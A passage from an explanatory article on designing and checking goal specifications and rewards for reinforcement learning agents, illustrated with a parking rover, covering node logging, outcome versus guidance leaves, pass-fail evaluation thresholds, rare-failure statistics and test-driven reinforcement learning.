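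Participants still found goals easier. In the main study, they rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and writing rewards took about 1.8 times as long. Confidence in a goal diagram is therefore weak evidence that it is right. In a goal tree, the same mistake would be putting a temporary condition, such as being level with the next bay before reversing, under an AND node with "centred in the bay".

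A second group of 15 saw a specification and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. The tasks were simple and involved no chance, and nobody had to interpret weights or OR nodes, so a full goal tree may be harder to read. A similar test is easy to run on a goal tree. A colleague can look at the diagram, predict which of several recorded attempts gets the highest return, and compare the prediction with the calculated returns.

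### Watching and judging the trained agent

The program should log the value of every node during training. At an AND node, the log shows whether one subgoal is improving while another stays flat. At an OR node, the program should also record which child sets the value, since a child that always sets it may have the wrong weight or label. A value outside the 0 to 1 range usually means a leaf was not scaled, and a leaf stuck at exactly 0 or 1 may have too narrow a range.

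It also helps to mark which leaves measure outcomes and which only guide the agent towards them, because an agent can score well on guidance and badly on outcomes, and a single total doesn't show the difference. For the rover, contact is an outcome, while keeping a distance from objects is largely guidance. Knox and colleagues found such guidance, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, in at least 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars. Of the ten papers they examined in detail, eight used guidance, and none of those eight explicitly separated it from the true objective.

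If the trained agent does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest editing a copy of that attempt to remove the odd behaviour, then comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour, whereas a higher return for the edited copy means the fault more likely lies in training.

The final evaluation should measure whether the agent met its goals. Schwan and Glesner's target regions show this directly, but with GO4RES the developer has to add thresholds. For the rover, the tests might require it to finish within 10 centimetres of the centre, line up within 3 degrees of the markings, come to a stop, and never touch anything. The results should include how often the agent passes each test and how often it passes all four in the same attempt, because an agent that passes each one 90% of the time could pass all four in as few as 60% of attempts.

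Detecting rare failures takes many attempts. A rover that crashes in 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a crash. Ruling out a crash rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a crash.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) builds such tests into training. Pass-fail tests define success for a whole attempt, and "indicative" tests return numbers, such as average speed, that guide learning. A program compares pairs of attempts by a fixed order of priorities, in which passing more tests outranks better numbers. A neural network then learns a reward from these comparisons, so nobody has to choose weights. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the resulting agents matched or outperformed agents trained on hand-written rewards.

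Yu, Wu and Ke prove that training does not move the policy further from the set of policies that pass every test, provided the learned reward never ranks an attempt further from success above a closer one. The program can't measure that distance directly, because no one knows in advance which attempts would pass. It uses the priority rules instead, so the guarantee depends on how well those rules reflect the distance.

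The leaf measurements in a goal tree could serve as indicative tests, and thresholds on those measurements could serve as pass-fail tests. The learned reward would no longer have a readable weight for each goal, but the developer would have an explicit definition of success to test the agent against.
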